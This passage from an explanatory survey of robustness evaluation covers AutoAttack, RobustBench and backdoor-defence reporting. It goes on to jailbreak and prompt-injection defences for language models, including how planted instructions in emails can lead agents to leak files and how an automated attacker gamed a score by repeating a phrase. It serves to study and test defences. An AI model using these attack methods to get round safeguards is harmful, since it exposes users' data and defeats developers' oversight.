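Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the others have 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 still gives −0.5. The loss becomes positive when another class has the highest logit. The formula needs a third class, so it can't be used on a detector whose only outputs are "harmless" and "suspicious".

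AutoAttack adds two existing attacks of different types. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack is a black-box search that uses no gradients. The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so the final score counts errors image by image, in line with the checklist.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. The suite is useful largely because it is consistent. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 50.5% with the new loss, and APGD left 48.5%. The gap is small, but APGD didn't have to be tuned for each model.

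Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Someone can still design a defence that a fixed suite fails to break. By Carlini's analogy, the suite is like trying to decode every cipher by shifting the letters back by 13, which fails if the cipher shifted them by 14.

### What RobustBench leaves out

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers on public leaderboards. The organisers fix the budget for each dataset and run the tests themselves. They require a public paper and normally also the trained model. If a developer doesn't supply the model, they mark the result as unverified.

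Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions. The model must have usable gradients, which excludes defences like thermometer encoding that round their inputs. It must give the same answer every time, which excludes random resizing and dropout. It must not solve an optimization problem for each input, as some image-cleaning defences do. They argue that defences outside these limits usually just make attacks harder to run, and that no standard test measures their robustness reliably. They acknowledge that randomness can also bring real robustness, so an excluded defence may still be robust, but testing it requires an attack designed for it.

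The leaderboards also exclude detectors, since scores depend only on whether a classifier gives the right label. A model gets no credit for rejecting a manipulated image. Measures such as robust risk with detection do count such rejections as correct, but they would need a separate ranking.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets all three conditions. The k-winners-take-all defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the figure by more than ten points after the gradient attacks, which is the warning sign described in the checklist. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

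People who use AutoAttack outside the leaderboard may miss such warnings. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only that network, with a very small learning rate, for at most one pass through the data. The combined model's gradients became almost useless to an attacker, although it contained no rounding or randomness. Square Attack still partly worked, but picking one of three such models at random for each query defeated it too.

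This random ensemble, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the cleaning networks, scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, well above any model on the leaderboard. An adaptive attack cut the score to 18.2%. AutoAttack detected the randomness but only displayed an easily missed message recommending its version for random models. That version uses only gradient attacks, which this defence had disabled.

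### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 listed 98 defended models. Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranked first, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. The best-known early model with adversarial training, from 2018, has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the bottom four defences have less than 2%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leader has 42.66%.

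Every model in the CIFAR-10 top ten dates from 2023 or 2024. The ranking alone doesn't show whether progress has slowed or developers have stopped submitting their models.

The leaderboard has one column for AutoAttack's result and another for the lowest reported accuracy. The largest gap between the two is for k-winners-take-all, and the next largest are for models that add a component to an existing robust network. The table compares four of these models with the networks they were built on. MeanSparse is an operator added to a finished network, and the neural ODE is a block designed to make the network's output more stable.

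| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson's network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on Peng's network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on Wang's network (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, on Rebuffi's network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to add between one and five points under AutoAttack, but each model was slightly less robust than the original under a better-chosen attack. The attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA, which replaces a component that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation. The attack on the neural ODE used adversarial images made on Rebuffi's original network. Both methods were on the 2019 checklist, so the developers could have found these results themselves.

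RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result for the neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but not its results for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10. The automatic warning depends on Square Attack finding errors that the gradient attacks missed, so it can't detect errors that both miss. For most models on the leaderboard, the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known robust accuracy are identical, which may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack.

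Later papers don't always use corrected figures. In July 2026 Bunzel still called MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. According to the checklist, researchers should compare their work with an earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack. By that measure, MeanSparse would rank second.

A paper that mentions AutoAttack may also have run only part of it. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses three of the four attacks and a quarter of the test images. The paper discloses this and reports that its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. That difference doesn't matter in most comparisons, but it is as large as some of the gaps between leading models.

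The RobustBench organisers do not expect AutoAttack to replace adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. The RobustBench home page describes the two as complementary and says that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition".

### The same attack in different software

Reporting only the name of an attack can give too little information. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares implementations of gradient attacks. The study ran 102 implementations against nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each had the same query limit, which counted both model outputs and gradient computations, and AttackBench recorded the best adversarial image found at any point instead of the last one.

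To score an attack, AttackBench plots the model's accuracy against the budget, along with a second curve showing the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks achieved at each budget. A smaller area between the curves gives a higher score, which AttackBench calls optimality. An attack that matches the best result at every budget scores 100%. The score covers the whole range of budgets because an attack may look strong at one budget and weak at another.

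The APGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found implementations that crashed or mixed up the labels. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report using APGD even though one ran a far weaker test. A report should name the library and the settings as well as the attack.

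An optimality score compares an attack with the other attacks in the collection. A high score means that no other attack did much better, but the attack may still have missed some adversarial images. If a defence made all 102 implementations fail in the same way, the best of them would still score well.

### What published papers report

The most detailed recent count of reporting habits covers defences against backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner of an image. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at leading conferences on AI and security.

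| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Release code | about 80% |
| Consider an attacker who adapts to the defence | about 58% |
| Report accuracy on clean inputs, AI conferences | about 48% |
| Report accuracy on clean inputs, security conferences | about 39% |
| Test on ImageNet | about 20% |
| Report how well hidden the attack was | 5% (9 papers) |

According to the review's introduction, developers almost never test against attackers who know the defence, but this conflicts with the review's own count of 58%. The count is the better evidence, although considering such an attacker is only a minimal requirement, which many of the image defences that failed in 2020 had met.

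Clean accuracy is the first test on the 2019 checklist, and fewer than half of these papers report it. Abad and colleagues show why it matters by running published defences on three datasets. On CIFAR-100, some defences stopped the hardest backdoor only by cutting clean accuracy to below 10%. On ImageNet, only one defence removed the backdoors and kept the model useful. A paper that reported only the attack's success rate would have made defences that left the model unusable look successful.

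They also found defences that failed against simple attacks. In one set of tests, the oldest and most common backdoor attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence. Testing only against sophisticated attackers can therefore miss failures too, and Abad and colleagues recommend testing against attacks of varying difficulty.

Backdoors are planted during training, so these percentages don't apply directly to detectors of altered inputs. But Apruzzese and colleagues' survey found a comparable gap in network intrusion research, where papers often lacked checks that the altered traffic still worked.

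### Official guidance and the gap for detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (Vassilev et al., 2025) gives developers common terms for an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps them state a threat model. It is not a test procedure, so two developers can both claim "white-box" robustness in the report's sense after running attacks of very different strength.

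The European Union's AI Act introduces strict requirements for the robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, as Cinà and colleagues note. These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Cinà and colleagues worry that a certificate of robustness could be worthless if the tests behind it were flawed. For example, a system might pass with one of the two library versions of APGD they discuss and fail with the other.

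None of these documents or test suites is a reporting standard for detectors. The 2019 checklist includes a ROC curve but leaves the threshold to the developer, and RobustBench doesn't rank models that reject inputs. Developers have therefore chosen different false positive rates. Chen and colleagues set their detector of suspicious queries to 0.1%, tests of text detectors commonly use 1% or 5%, and Raghuram and colleagues allowed up to 20% for their image detector. Detection rates measured at such different settings aren't directly comparable.

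Croce and colleagues think RobustBench's structure could be extended to malware detection, but say this would take specialists in the field. The specialists would have to replace the fixed budget with a rule for deciding whether an altered program still works, and the Android experiments show how easily a quick check can give the wrong answer.

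## Defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because every test image has a known label and every attacker works under the same limits. Tests of language-model safeguards lack both, and they have to cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as helping to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the user's AI agent may follow them and send the attacker the user's private files.

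Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore planted instructions. Many also add filters, which are detectors that check the model's input, output or both, and block whatever they flag.

### No distance, no budget and no label

Prompts have no measure of distance comparable to those used for images. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while rewording it completely can leave its meaning unchanged. A jailbreaker also has no original prompt to stay close to because, like the spammer Gilmer and colleagues describe, they write the input from scratch and can make it look as strange as they like.

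Without a distance measure, attacks can't be bounded by ε, so the natural limits are on the attacker's effort, measured in queries, hours of work or money spent. Researchers haven't agreed on any of these limits. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

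Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier. A tester can compare the classifier's answer with the true label, but someone has to judge whether a language model's reply about weapons is accurate and detailed enough to help. Prompt injection is easier to score because software can check whether the agent followed the injected instruction, such as sending an email.

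### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defences of four kinds.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Highest success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that reminds the model of its real task or rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 98% to 100% |
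| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Adds a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% to 99% for the others |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that planted instructions should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% and 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, but the new attack reached 96%. The Data Sentinel paper reported that its defence detected almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones, but the new attack evaded it every time.

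The researchers used three automated attacks and a contest for human attackers, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. One automated attack uses gradients, as attacks on images do, but they found it unreliable on text. Another trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress. The third is a search of up to 800 queries in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.

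In tests of filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often wouldn't see. Knowing about a defence helped attackers but wasn't always necessary. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

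The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 people. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read, watched what the agent did and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, and human judges ruled on appeals when the check went wrong.

At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because it treats hundreds of them as one attacker and the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

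An automated attack can also exploit the scoring instead of the defence. To test StruQ, the attacker had to make the model output a chosen phrase. The attacking model soon learned to repeat the phrase many times, which makes a language model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but, like the trivial attack on overlapping classes, exploited no flaw in the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

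### What the defences added

The table gives the AgentDojo results for the search and for the fixed attack that comes with the benchmark. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
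| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used that attack to test a useless filter on that model could therefore have reported a perfect result.

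According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the prompting defences add no robustness to an undefended model. The Gemini results fit this claim, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect a larger budget to close such gaps, though they didn't test this. They may be right, since results varied a lot between runs.

Filters can also make an agent much less useful. With Protect AI or PIGuard, Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the researchers doubt it would keep this advantage if its operator lowered the false positive rate to a level users would accept. PromptGuard stopped few attacks but lowered Gemini's task completion rate by only two percentage points in their tests, although they describe all the filters as substantially harmful to usefulness.

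The study left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material. Planted instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers point out that these defences suit only some tasks. The study's results are strong evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising an attack, but not against every defence.

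*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) later supported that distinction. It tested defences using a language model that tried to extract secrets from other models and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a particular secret in a reply is much easier than recognising every kind of harmful advice, so this result is only weak evidence that similar checks would stop jailbreaks.

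### When a reply counts as a success

Early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. But a model may avoid refusing and still give a vague or useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a grader designed to measure how useful the reply would be to someone with a harmful goal.

Graders of jailbreak attempts can differ greatly in accuracy. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two graders with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. A grader that looked for refusal phrases agreed with the experts on 62% of the replies and counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes. A GPT-4 grader agreed with them on 92% and counted 4.8% of the failed attacks as successes.

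Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on two sets of replies that people had labelled. One grader, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the reply answers each, and adds up the weighted scores. It matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the 400 replies in one set and 95.2% of the 330 in the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

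The set of 330 replies contains no outright refusals, and people judged only 73 to be successful jailbreaks. A grader that labelled every reply a failure would therefore be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench grader, which uses a single overall verdict from a language model, was right 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that this grader counted 85 successes, of which about 30 were false, and missed about 18 real ones. More than a third of its reported successes are therefore wrong, but the two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the measured success rate is 26% instead of the true 22%.

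The same developers made JADES and the set of 400 replies, and they may have built the same idea of success into both, so JADES's result on the other set is better evidence. The human labels are also imperfect, and both sets are in English and contain replies from older models.

Automated graders can also miss successful attacks. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person relabelled 618 replies, most chosen because they were hard for the automated grader to classify. The person counted 494 successful attacks and the grader 402. Where the grader's repeated judgements had split, it agreed with the person no better than chance. The person gave the same label 93% of the time on a second look. A defence tested with this grader could look safer than it is, at least on borderline replies.

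An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards may receive a detailed reply that is wrong. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as little as 32%. Developers shouldn't rely on this effect, because Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that complex jailbreaks reduced the abilities of the most advanced models very little.

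### Harmless replies behind a filter

If a filter blocks a harmless question about cleaning with bleach and the user rewords it to get an answer, the user has evaded the filter. This should not count as a jailbreak, because the user has only got around a false positive. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) makes the same point about its own grader, which matched human judges on 98 of 100 conversations. The grader measures whether the model did what it was asked, so the test set must contain only harmful requests.

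Some false positives are deliberate. In 2026 Anthropic said that the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5 have a "safety margin", meaning they block some probably harmless requests in order to catch more of the harmful ones. A jailbreak that gets one of these requests answered may do no damage.

Anthropic has proposed grading cybersecurity jailbreaks by severity. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero, regardless of the other factors.

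One example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's output is the same in both cases, so under this proposal nobody can judge a jailbreak's severity from the reply alone. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also proposed a severity scale.

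### Queries, hours and dollars

*The Attacker Moves Second* puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, and argues that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. The paper's search attack seldom needed much computation. When it succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

The success rate of a single attempt can be misleading when attackers can easily try many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The real figure could be lower, because a model may refuse some requests every time, or higher, because attackers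 learn from their failures.

Success rates in contests also depend on who takes part. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of contestants' submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. But on another model, the share was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Adding a filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the increase probably reflects differences in who took part.

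Testers can also measure effort in working time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Such a result refutes the claim that a safeguard stops attackers, though the safeguard may still slow them down.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that combines known techniques automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It used the results to estimate the cost for an attacker with the same toolkit.

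| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The two low figures are good evidence of weakness, because FAR.AI found jailbreaks. They leave out the work of building the toolkit, although some of its ingredients were easy to find online. The $14,000 figure is weaker evidence of strength, because it describes one toolkit used by a low-effort attacker. On some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so an expert might also break the two strongest models for less.

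### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that filters a model's input and output. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a language model produce many examples of each, and trains the filters on them.

To test a prototype defence, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so the result is weak evidence about the robustness of a system that people would want to use.

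An improved version raised the refusal rate on harmless conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four entrants got answers to all eight, and Anthropic then ruled on each case:

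- One had found a universal jailbreak.
- One was borderline, partly because the entrant had fed the model parts of the last answer.
- Two had answered every question, but not with a jailbreak that met the contest's definition of universal.

Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Its doubts about the borderline case seem right, because a safeguard hasn't failed to protect information that the attacker supplied.

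How often this defence failed depends on what counts as a break. Each of the 339 participants in Anthropic's main results got at least one forbidden question answered. The defence therefore failed hundreds of times by the standard of the bird-or-bicycle contest, where one confident error was enough to lose, but only once by Anthropic's standard, which requires a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's standard makes sense if an attacker needs many answers to build a weapon, but a defence with no known universal jailbreak may still have known jailbreaks that work on some questions.

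An automated grader decided whether each reply had enough detail in common with an unguarded model's answer. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if they had been graded properly. The grader also helped the attackers, because a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas an operator could normally investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses.

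The next version of the filters blocked 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use. Anthropic reports 198,000 attempts against it over more than 1,700 hours. They uncovered one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is far more effort than most developers report, and better evidence than a fixed test, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

Current bounties reveal less to outsiders. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that yields detailed information about biological threats, under criteria the company applies at its sole discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) has since made its programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

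Participants in both companies' programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements. This keeps dangerous methods out of circulation, but if a company announces no breaks, readers can't tell whether thousands of skilled people failed or hardly anyone tried. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, and call for a system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago. Gleave heads FAR.AI, whose staff look for jailbreaks.

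### Computer security or a fixed benchmark

*The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that testing language-model defences is more like computer security than like research on adversarial images. Image researchers had clear definitions and effective algorithms that needed little compute. In computer security, experts usually write an attack by hand for one target and use software only to help. The paper therefore recommends that developers try to break their own defences by hand and release them in a form that outsiders can easily attack.

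Such tests are expensive, depend on who takes part and are hard to repeat, which is the main argument for fixed benchmarks. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, wants attacks that anyone can audit and regenerate, and categories stable enough to compare results over time. Its main measure in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and under attack.

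A fixed test can also check every model for false positives in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on whether they refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

Failing a fixed test shows that known methods can break a model, but passing is less informative because the model may have been trained on the attacks in the test. FAR.AI built its minimal standard from attacks that some developers already defend against, and its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security.

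Gray Swan reduces that risk by keeping its test items private, and it draws its attacks from public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes. Reusing contest attacks makes human ingenuity part of a repeatable test, but those attacks can't adapt to a defence built later.
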